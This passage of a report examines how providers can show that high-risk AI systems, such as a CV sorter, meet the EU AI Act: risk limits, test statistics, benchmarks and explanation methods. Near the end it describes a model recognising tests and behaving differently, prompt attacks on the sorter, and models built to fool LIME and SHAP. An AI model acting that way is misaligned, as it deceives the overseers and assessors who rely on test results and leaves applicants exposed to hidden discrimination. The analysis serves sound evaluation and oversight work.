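The draft's annexes give examples of hazards, explain the process, discuss fundamental rights, describe evidence for setting criteria, and compare the draft with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. None of them provides a list of tests or thresholds, and the provider still chooses which test to use.

The draft does not set a pass mark. It requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Article 9 of the Act likewise requires that the risk remaining after safeguards "is judged to be acceptable", without giving a figure.

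Suppose the maker of the CV sorter tests 1,000 pairs of applications. In eight pairs (0.8%), the version with a man's name reaches the shortlist and the version with a woman's name does not. The sorter would pass if the maker had set its limit at 1% and fail if it had set the limit at 0.5%. Either limit, or even one of 30%, would be objective in the sense that two people who read the same result would reach the same verdict.

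To defend its limit, the firm has to connect the score with harm to people. If 100,000 women a year applied through the software and the test rate of 0.8% held in practice, about 800 of them would miss a shortlist because of their first names. The firm would then have to judge how serious that is, whether some of them would have got the job, and how many mistakes a recruiter would catch, none of which it can work out from the test rate alone.

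The draft gives the firm some help with this decision through clauses on the process for setting and updating acceptability criteria, and an annex on objective evidence for them. It also ties the decision to sell a system to the generally acknowledged state of the art. If competing products had error rates of 0.1% on a comparable test, a limit of 1% would be hard to justify. If they all had rates of 3%, a provider that met the 1% limit could show that it was ahead of the market, but the comparison would not prove that the remaining discrimination was acceptable.

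The provider must also set criteria for the overall risk, as Article 9 requires, and not just for each separate risk. The sorter might pass separate tests for sex, age and career breaks but still repeatedly reject older women who had taken time off to raise children.

Fundamental rights make the choice harder. The draft's annex on these rights has a part on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with them. A factory can estimate how often a machine will injure someone and compare the figure with past accidents, but there is no accepted way to weigh an unfair rejection against faster recruitment. An applicant rejected because of her sex may also have a claim under discrimination law, even if the software stayed within the provider's limit.

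The draft could still change before publication. Its cover page carries the warning that it is "not a European Standard", and some of its references are already out of date. For example, it incorporates requirements from part 1 of the prEN 18229 series, which it lists under a title covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, those topics had been split into three parts.

### Are process standards enough?

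Standards like EN 18286 and prEN 18228 are often called process standards because they specify how a company should reach a decision and leave the result to the company. This approach makes sense because the Act covers exam scoring, border control and medical software, and no single accuracy figure could suit them all. A mistake that is tolerable in an initial sort of job applications may not be in a system that helps diagnose cancer. Numerical limits can also become outdated, since a limit that is demanding for today's systems might be trivial to meet in two years, and revising a European standard takes time.

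Manufacturers have also taken this approach for more than 20 years under ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices. The statement about acceptable risk levels in prEN 18228 closely follows that standard's scope. ANEC, which represents consumers, supports EN 18286 on the grounds that it turns legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. An auditor can check whether a firm wrote down its threshold before the test, who approved the threshold and what happened after a failure.

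But a firm can follow the process carefully and still use a weak test. It might choose easy examples, report an average that hides poor results for a small group, or set a limit its product already meets. The unexplained limits in the Austrian emotion recognition study show how easily this can happen, even without bad faith.

The comparison with medical devices is also only partly reassuring, because makers of many such devices need approval from a notified body, must produce clinical evidence, and can often consult standards for their type of device. The maker of a CV sorter uses internal control and has no comparable body of evidence to consult, so the choice of limit matters more and fewer people examine it.

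A standard that covers only process also fits poorly with the Commission's criteria. Under its checklist, tests should be reproducible, there should be little room for arbitrary choices, and requirements about a product's design and properties are preferable to requirements about a company's competence or resources. Yet prEN 18228 has a clause on the competence of personnel and lets the provider choose the acceptable level of risk. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found that the level of detail of the technical requirements was one of the main problems. The citation of EN 18286 shows that a process standard can pass the Commission's assessment, but that standard supports Article 17, which is itself about process, so the precedent may not help much with Article 9.

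A provider that followed a cited version of prEN 18228 could reasonably claim the presumption for its risk management process. It is less clear whether the presumption would also cover the limit the provider chose, because the standard would contain no limit to follow. A market surveillance authority could accept that the process was sound and still argue that a 1% rate of discrimination was too high. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, providers should keep the evidence behind each limit as well as a record that they set it.

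Standards could reduce the problem by setting out the test method without setting a pass mark. A bias standard could specify how many cases to test for each group and require the provider to report the worst result as well as the average. A customer or authority could then compare the scores of two CV sorters and see which was better. Such rules are most likely to appear in the draft on bias, whose title includes "concepts, measures and requirements", and in the drafts on accuracy and computer vision. The accuracy standard is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a universal minimum score.

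### Who makes these choices

Setting a pass mark for discrimination would be a political decision as well as a technical one. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* says the standards as a whole involve "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights. Companies choose the limit for their own products unless the standard sets one, in which case a private committee chooses it for everyone.

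Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this committee in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working papers. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. This figure comes from a questionnaire, since the official membership list does not record experts' employers. The independent experts may also include consultants with paying clients, and the group wanted such consultants to name those clients.

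CEN and CENELEC generally share working documents only with the organisations taking part. Their code of conduct also limits what experts may reveal about who attended a meeting. Some information is public. ETUC, the European trade union confederation that leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, promised a report on the November 2025 plenary meeting in Copenhagen in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

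The Commission replied that releasing drafts or minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also argued that these documents have no legal effect and so are not covered by a 2024 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked whether the Commission could legally require more openness in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

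Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the decision summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

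The suggestions do not oblige CEN or CENELEC to publish anything. If the final risk management standard still contains no acceptable levels, outsiders may therefore be unable to find out whether the committee considered minimum levels for particular uses, who opposed them and why. Those reasons would help a provider defending its own limit, and an authority that thinks the limit is too lenient.

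## What can evaluations prove about a high-risk system?

An evaluation can show that one version of a system, used in a stated way, fails no more often than a certain rate on cases like those in the test. This is useful evidence, but it supports a much narrower claim than "the system is accurate" or "the system is fair". The standards let the provider choose most of the tests and limits, so the provider also has to work out which versions, uses and cases each result covers.

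### What each kind of test supports

Test results are stronger evidence of conformity with some articles than with others. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists eight requirements in Article 15, six of which address risks specific to AI, such as a lack of robustness or poisoned training data. Article 10 also contains many such requirements, whereas Article 9 is mostly about process. A good test can therefore provide much of the evidence needed to show conformity with Article 15, but under Article 9 it mainly informs a decision about risk that people still have to make.

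Accuracy tests compare a system's answers with answers known to be right. They provide direct evidence of conformity with Article 15, but they depend on test data being relevant and representative, as Article 10 requires. "Accuracy" has a wider meaning here than in statistics. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that the Commission's request to the standards bodies defines it as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed.

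For skin cancer software, the right answers are fairly clear, because a laboratory can examine the mole. They are harder to establish for the CV sorter. Its maker will probably use the decisions of past recruiters, so a score of 95% means that the sorter agrees with those recruiters 95% of the time. The score does not measure whether the sorter finds good employees, and if the recruiters undervalued women, a sorter that does the same will score higher.

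Robustness tests use damaged, unusual or reworded input to help show conformity with Article 15(4), which covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Adversarial tests mostly help show conformity with Article 15(5), on cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to reconcile the legal and technical vocabulary.

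Tests with random errors and tests with deliberate attacks prove different things. If testers run 1,000 randomly chosen CVs with ordinary typing errors through a CV sorter, the failure rate is an estimate for CVs of that kind. If they try 1,000 hidden instructions and none works, they have not estimated the risk of attack, because a dishonest applicant will look for one that does. A successful attack proves that the sorter has a weakness, but a failed one proves little unless the file also records who made the attempts, how long they spent and what access they had.

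Bias tests are stronger evidence of conformity with some articles than with others. The test that swaps first names examines the sorter's output. It is good evidence for the risk assessment under Article 9 and for the section of the technical documentation on discriminatory impacts. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data sets for biases that could lead to discrimination, and here the test is only indirect evidence, because a model can turn out biased even when its data look balanced. The test also covers only one way of discriminating, since a sorter could ignore names and still mark down every applicant who took a career break to raise children.

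Real-world trials test the system with real applicants and recruiters. Article 9 allows them, and Article 60 sets conditions, including informed consent and the ability to reverse the system's decisions. The Act generally exempts research and testing before sale, but not real-world trials, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) indicates. These trials provide the most direct evidence that a system does its job. They can also show whether recruiters notice its mistakes, which is relevant to Article 14.

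In a real-world trial of a CV sorter, the employer finds out how the shortlisted applicants perform but not how the rejected ones would have performed. It could fill part of this gap by interviewing a few rejected applicants chosen at random.

### Choosing what to measure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide an accuracy evaluation into four choices: the metrics, the balance between them, the data and the threshold. They argue that each choice involves a judgement about which errors are acceptable.

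Their main example is skin cancer, and they begin with an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma. Like the sorter that rejects every applicant, software that tells everyone they are healthy would score 99.8% and be useless. Now suppose that a better tool finds 18 of the 20 and also sends 500 healthy people to a specialist. Here is how it would score on four common metrics:

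| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 95.0% |
| Recall | Share of the cancers that the tool finds | 90.0% |
| Precision | Share of the warnings that are right | 3.5% |
| F1 score | Precision and recall combined (their harmonic mean) | 0.07 |

The useful tool has lower accuracy than the useless one, and its F1 score looks very poor. Whether finding 18 cancers justifies 500 unnecessary appointments is a medical and moral question, and a combined score hides it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately, though they note that the provider must then choose a threshold for each.

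The right performance threshold depends on what the system is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should perform better than dermatologists, while software that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer may not need to be as good. This fits Recital 74 of the Act, which applies Article 8's test of intended purpose and state of the art to accuracy.

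*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes setting a robustness threshold by subtracting the largest drop the provider will tolerate from the level claimed in the technical documentation. The threshold is the result or a minimum for the field, whichever is higher. If the maker of the CV sorter claims that 96% of reworded CVs keep their ranking, tolerates a drop of two percentage points and works in a field with a minimum of 90%, the sorter has to reach 94%. This makes the choice of threshold easy to audit. But a firm that claims only 91% has to reach only 90%, so providers can lower their threshold by claiming less unless the minimum is demanding, and someone still has to justify the minimum.

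An average also shows little about how the system treats one person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) addresses this problem through predictive multiplicity, which occurs when several models with the same overall accuracy give different answers about the same case. A firm could train ten equally accurate sorters and find that five shortlist a certain applicant and five reject her. Whether she was shortlisted would then depend on which sorter the firm sold, and the accuracy score would not show this.

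### How many trials are enough?

The simplest case is a test with no failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.1%. Thirty clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 9.5%, though they might look convincing in a demonstration.

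A provider can still make a strong claim after a few failures, but it needs more trials to support it. The table shows how many trials it needs to say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than the stated limit.

| Failures found | Trials for a limit of 1% | Trials for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
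| 3 | 773 | about 7,800 |

The provider has to set the number of trials in advance. If it adds more each time the sorter fails and stops as soon as the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The same calculation applies to the earlier example, in which the sorter treated eight out of 1,000 pairs of applications differently and the firm's limit was 1%. The observed rate of 0.8% is below the limit, but the upper bound is about 1.4%. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the firm could have had at most four failures. A test plan should therefore specify whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound. The Act does not settle this, but applying the limit to the upper bound is stricter and easier to defend.

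Machine-learning researchers more often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the original one and measuring how much the score varies. This works well for an ordinary accuracy score, but not when the original test has no failures, because every new set will also have none and the estimated failure rate will be zero with no uncertainty.

The bound depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the trials come from real use. Three thousand trials without a failure on applications from Dutch office workers do not bound the failure rate on applications from Portuguese nurses. A random sample of the applications customers receive would satisfy this assumption, but a new product has no customers yet, so the provider has to argue that its sample resembles the applications they will receive.

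It is also easy to use test cases that aren't independent. Ten versions of one CV in different fonts are closer to one trial than to ten. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a similar problem in skin cancer data, where one patient may have supplied several images, and suggest it may be better to split the data by patient than by image.

The graders also have to recognise failures. If they notice only 80% of them, 300 trials with no recorded failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.25%. Finally, the system has to stay the same after testing. A new version of the underlying language model, or even a new prompt, makes the product a different system from the one tested.

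Testing each subgroup separately takes many more trials. Suppose the firm wants a bound of 1% for each combination of two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups. That makes 40 groups and requires about 12,000 clean trials. Each bound still has a 5% chance of being wrong, so some of the 40 may well be wrong. To be 95% sure that they all hold, the firm needs about 670 clean trials per group, or nearly 27,000 in total.

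Even a large random sample can contain too few members of a small group to show how well the system works for them. If a group makes up 0.5% of applicants, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 15 of its members. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% overall but 18% for that group. To tighten the group's bound, the firm has to seek out more applications from the group, then weight the results when it calculates the overall rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that developers who cannot balance a test set for every combination of characteristics often balance each characteristic separately, which can hide poor performance for, say, Black women.

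Comparing groups takes even more data. If a sorter shortlists 20% of men and 18% of equally qualified women, the firm needs about 6,000 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test that swaps a man's name for a woman's on the same CV takes far fewer CVs, because the two versions are otherwise identical, but it measures only the effect of the name.

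### Turning the Act into benchmarks

Tests on this scale are expensive, which makes public benchmarks a tempting substitute. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to connect such benchmarks to the Act. The team, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, started from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, derived technical requirements from the legal text, and looked for a benchmark for each requirement. COMPL-AI has eighteen technical requirements and connects twelve of them to public benchmarks, according to *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for assessing language models in light of the Act.

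Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 benchmarks on twelve language models and converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The models are now outdated, but the results are still a good guide to what such scores can show.

| Requirement | What the benchmarks tested | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Whether answers survived misspelling, rewording and other changes | 0.53 to 0.90 |
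| Resistance to attack | Whether hand-written prompts could make the model break its rules | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| Absence of bias | Whether the model fell back on stereotypes or wrote differently about different groups | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Fairness | Whether judgements of income depended on sex, and recommendations on personal traits | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Interpretability | Whether the model's confidence matched how often it was right | 0.61 to 0.98 |
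| User privacy | Whether the model had memorised certain personal details | 1 for every model |
| Traceability | Whether the text carried a watermark | 0 for every model |

Several of these tests cover only a small part of the requirement. Confidence that matches performance is valuable, but a recruiter cannot use it to learn why the sorter rejected someone. The perfect privacy scores do not mean that the models protected privacy perfectly, because Guldimann and colleagues could not see most models' training data and had to check blindly for the details of some individuals. They found no suitable benchmark for explainability or for corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome.

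The team took an unweighted average of the scores because the Act does not rank its requirements. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.86 for bias and 0.50 for fairness, while Yi-34B scored 0.74 and 0.62, so both received 0.68 for the principle that covers the two. An employer choosing a model for recruitment would care about the difference, since the fairness tests are closer to actual decisions about people.

Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that they cannot translate its scores into conclusions about compliance until there are concrete standards. They also tested models in isolation, whereas a high-risk system includes prompts, other software and people. They still concluded that none of the twelve models was compliant, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little about training, not because of the benchmark results.

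The developers have since rebuilt the suite on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. They say on the project's software page (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, *COMPL-AI*) that they are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or that models may have seen in training. They have also changed how some tests work. Multiple-choice tests, for example, now use the model's full written answer instead of the probabilities it assigned to each option. The developers warn that old and new scores are not comparable, even on the same benchmark.

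*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reverses the approach of COMPL-AI, which started from the law and looked for benchmarks. It examines what popular benchmarks cover, using 194,955 questions from six of them, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and BBQ, a test for social bias. A language model classified each question by which of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies it tested. This list came from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, so it describes systemic risks rather than the requirements for high-risk systems.

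| Capability or tendency | Questions that tested it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
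| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks cannot show compliance on their own. The conclusion is sound, but the numbers require careful interpretation. The team excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks and did not include specialised tests of dangerous capabilities, so the zeros apply only to these six benchmarks, not to everything developers run. MMLU's usual test set has about 14,000 questions, so most of the 115,700 in the study probably come from practice material distributed with it.

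The labels are also less certain for rare categories. The team compared the language model's labels with those of human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But if only 17 questions in nearly 195,000 concern weapons, a sample of 597 probably contains none of them, so it can't be used to estimate how many such questions the model missed. The labels for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, look doubtful too. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the experts had checked only 30 questions from that benchmark.

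For the maker of a CV sorter, the study's most useful lesson is that labels can easily mislead. Philosophy exam questions about ethical theories make up most of the 813 questions that the study counts as tests of whether a model's aims conflict with human values. A model could answer them all correctly and still behave badly. The team also classed 88% of the questions as covering the risk of harmful manipulation, but only because it counted hallucination and bias as parts of that risk.

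A 2026 successor, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues), changes the questions as well as sorting them. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They varied each item in four ways, for example by changing its wording or register, and also placed it in an invented work setting with documents and an earlier conversation. When they scored each item by its lowest result instead of its average, the models' overall scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100.

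Some of that fall may be due to chance. A model that randomly behaves safely 90% of the time would score 90 on average, but behave safely in all five versions of an item only 59% of the time. Repeating the same wording several times would show how much of the difference comes from the wording. Still, a provider that tests only one version of each question cannot know which answer its customers will get.

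### Why a good score can mislead

The most basic danger is that a benchmark does not measure the property the law requires. No European benchmark measures it yet, and the JRC, the Commission's research centre, describes even the safety benchmarks for general-purpose models as still in development. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists guiding questions for providers in this situation. One is how they justify their own benchmark when no recognised one exists, for instance by comparing it with the academic literature. Another is whether they could update their metrics if the EU issued new benchmarks.

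A practical remedy is to have people who know the job read a random sample of the test items and say what each one measures. A similar review found problems in the study by Emmerson and colleagues, where a reviewer compared rewritten items with the originals and judged that 17% no longer tested the same harm. Experienced recruiters could review a hiring test this way, although they might share the blind spots of the recruiters whose decisions trained the sorter.

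Test questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Prandi and colleagues cite a study that found signs of this in many leading models, and note that OpenAI included data from two mathematics benchmarks in GPT-4's training. To address this, Emmerson and colleagues counted only altered versions of the public questions in their scores. This helps more against memorised wording than against memorised content.

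A held-out test is stronger. The maker of the CV sorter could collect applications written after the underlying model's training ended, so the model cannot have memorised them, then keep them private and use them only for the final assessment. The test becomes less reliable if the firm reuses it to choose between versions. Suppose the firm tries 20 versions of the sorter on the same 300 applications, and every version has a true failure rate of 2%. If their errors are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one version fails no more than twice, which would make its failure rate appear to be below 1%. The firm should choose its version on one set of data and test it once on another.

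Results also depend on the prompt, the tools and the tester's effort, as COMPL-AI's incompatible scores show. Researchers call drawing out what a model can do "elicitation". A tester who tries one simple prompt may miss an ability or a weakness that a determined user would find. Testers should record the exact configuration, their methods and the time they spent so that an assessor can recognise a weak test, although the record does not make the test stronger.

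The provider of a high-risk system is better off here than the developer of a general-purpose model. The sorter has a known purpose and a fixed prompt, so the firm can test the configuration its customers will use. The firm has less control if it rents the language model from another company that updates the model without notice.

The hardest problem to rule out is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A simple scoring program cannot do this, but a CV sorter built on a large language model might. The test that swaps first names is a well-known research method, so the model's training data probably describes it. Two CVs in the same session that differ only in the names "Anna" and "Thomas" would be a good clue that the model is being tested. Prandi and colleagues raise a related concern, that training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests in obvious tests while cleverer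 prompts still bring out the harmful behaviour.

This undermines the statistics. Suppose a firm runs 3,000 trials without a failure and the model recognises nine out of ten as tests. Only the other 300 are evidence of its normal behaviour, so the bound on its failure rate is 1%, not 0.1%. If the model recognises all 3,000, there is no bound. The firm usually does not know what proportion the model recognises. Developers of advanced models look for remarks in a model's written reasoning that a task seems artificial, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down, and methods for detecting this from its internal workings are still at the research stage.

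The firm can make the sorter less likely to recognise the test by submitting the two CVs in separate sessions, weeks apart, and mixing them with real applications. It can also run the sorter silently on real applications before anyone relies on its rankings. This removes the artificial test, but the firm still needs people to judge the results.

After sale, the provider can compare the system's behaviour in use with its test results, and Article 72 already requires it to have a monitoring plan. If the sorter processes 100,000 applications a year, recruiters could review a random 3,000 without seeing its rankings first. A clear rise in the failure rate would be a warning, whether the system had recognised that it was being tested, had memorised the questions, or was now sorting applications from different kinds of people. Monitoring has a great advantage over a benchmark because it uses real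 cases, but its results arrive after the provider has signed the declaration of conformity and some applicants have already lost their chance of an interview.

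## Can interpretability methods serve as evidence?

Interpretability methods can support specific claims about a high-risk system, but none can yet show on its own that the system meets one of the Act's requirements. The Act requires outputs that people can interpret, but it does not clearly require anyone to understand how a model works internally. A provider may still want to understand this, because behavioural tests give incomplete evidence, especially if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

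### Does the law require a look inside the model?

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the features that help explain an output and the information deployers need to interpret it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that a system's overseers can interpret its output correctly. It mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what they might take into account. Neither article names a method or refers to a model's internal workings.

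Annex IV, in the version published by the European Commission, requires the technical documentation to describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the objective that the system optimises, and how much its parameters matter. A developer could explain every weight in a credit-scoring formula that has twelve, but not in a CV sorter built on a large language model with billions. A sensible reading is that the documentation must explain the main inputs and design choices, though this is not explicit in the text.

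Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much Article 13 requires. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, reads it narrowly. He distinguishes understanding how a system works in general from understanding why it produced a particular output, and argues that information about capabilities and limitations can generally satisfy the article. Some uses may need more, such as a model simple enough to read directly or a method that explains individual outputs. Schnurr, a professor at the University of Regensburg, wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank. Several CERRE members, including Amazon and Microsoft, gave the project support or input, though the views are his own.

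*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) reads the Act more broadly, arguing that human operators must be able to understand how a system works and that providers should design for this instead of adding explanations afterwards. The recitals partly support this reading. Recital 72 refers to helping deployers understand how the system works, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that Recital 27 treats explainability as part of transparency.

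The dispute predates the Act's final text. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti et al., 2023) described one camp that expected the law to force companies to replace opaque models and another that thought explanation techniques might be enough. The narrow reading fits the binding text better, since Article 13 concerns outputs and recitals cannot create duties. But general information will not always be enough. For example, a recruiter who knows that a candidate-ranking tool is right 90% of the time still cannot tell which of its rankings are wrong.

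Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on an AI system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers most Annex III systems and applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A provider does not have to show conformity with Article 86, which lies outside Chapter III, Section 2. But an employer who must explain why it rejected an applicant will need information that only the provider has, and may ask for it before buying the system.

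Readings of the right to explanation also differ. Schnurr takes it to cover the system's role in the procedure but not the reasons for its output. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people should learn which data the system used and how it reached the result, because otherwise they could not recognise a violation and complain about it.

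BEUC relies on a 2025 judgment about data protection law, summarised in the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the company behind the check must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court said it might be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result, but that merely handing over an algorithm would not be enough.

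BEUC argues that the same standard should govern Article 86, which also uses the word "meaningful". However, Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, and a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that this may limit its practical effect. Article 86 probably matters most when a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help, since the data protection rule covers only fully automated decisions.

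None of these provisions expressly requires knowledge of a model's internals, but an explanation must be true. If an employer tells a rejected applicant that she lacked experience, when the system that sorted the applications had marked her down for a career break, the explanation is clear but false. To rule this out, the provider needs evidence about what drove the score, which can come from changing the inputs or from studying the model's internals.

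### Methods that explain single outputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, compares an applicant's score with the average score of a comparison group and gives each input a share of the difference:

applicant's score = average score + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + ...

To calculate the contributions, SHAP asks what the model would predict if it had only some of the applicant's details and took the rest from other people. Take a sorter with two inputs, experience and career breaks:

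| Details taken from the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Her experience | 50 |
| Her career break | 55 |
| Both | 30 |

If SHAP adds her experience first, the score falls by 10 points, and adding her career break then lowers it by another 20. In the opposite order, the break lowers the score by 5 points, and her experience then lowers it by 25. SHAP averages the two orders, so experience contributes −17.5 points and the career break −12.5. Together they account for the full drop from 60 to 30.

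Such numbers are easy to misread. The table shows that replacing the applicant's career break with other applicants' histories would raise her score by 20 points on average, from 30 to 50, not by the 12.5 points a recruiter might infer. The two inputs interact, and a single number for each cannot fully express that.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) uses a medical example to show how SHAP values can mislead. A model predicts heart disease, and the SHAP values for age are negative for patients of about 43 and close to zero at 53. A doctor would naturally conclude that the predicted risk rises with age. In one of the paper's cases, however, raising only the patient's age lowers the prediction, because the contributions of other inputs change too. SHAP values reliably support this kind of conclusion only if the model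 is additive, meaning that it adds up separate effects that do not influence one another.

A feature's measured contribution also depends on the comparison group. Suppose a sorter gives two points for each year of experience, and an applicant has four years. Compared with all applicants, who average three years, her experience contributes +2. Compared with shortlisted applicants, who average eight, it contributes −8. Both figures are correct, so a provider could truthfully present her experience as an advantage or a disadvantage.

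To produce a counterfactual explanation, an algorithm searches for a similar input that would have led to the other outcome and reports the difference between the two. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank rejects a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she needs $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again. She assumes that more money can only help and that being two years older will not matter, but both assumptions may be false for a complex model. Günther and colleagues prove that a person can learn nothing reliable about the model from a counterfactual if both small changes to the suggested values can undo the approval and the same advice can fail for very similar applicants. A counterfactual that is stable in either respect provides some information, though the stable range may be too narrow to help.

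Günther and colleagues propose adding an "explanation card" that states where an explanation holds. They built one for a loan model trained on German credit data. The explanation is that an applicant should open a savings account and put at least 100 Deutschmarks in it, and the card adds that this holds only if the applicant does not also open a checking account. The card for the heart disease model shows how much the prediction changes when the ages of the 50 most similar patients are varied. If the changes range widely, the doctor should not read the SHAP plot as a guide to the effect of age. Such cards would suit the instructions for use under Article 13, though Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether they reduce misreadings.

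### Choosing between explanations

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% had encountered such disagreements in their everyday work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

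A provider with something to hide can exploit this freedom. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts developers debugging their own model, who want the true explanation, with a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who might sue. The bank would prefer an explanation that is hard to contest, and because many are technically defensible, it can choose one that suits it without anyone noticing. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations added after a decision cannot achieve the law's aims when the two sides have opposing interests. An outsider can usually check only whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, and would do better to test the decisions directly.

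Developers can also manipulate explanations deliberately. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, query the model with artificial inputs that often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but gave harmless answers to the artificial ones, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

Bordt and colleagues were writing about the 2021 draft of the Act, but their argument applies well to internal control. A provider that uses SHAP to find out why its CV sorter rejects nurses has every reason to want the right answer. The same SHAP plot is weaker evidence when the provider puts it in the technical documentation to reassure an authority, because the provider chose the method, the comparison group and the examples. Explanation cards, which Bordt helped to develop, show the limits of an explanation, but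 the provider still prepares them.

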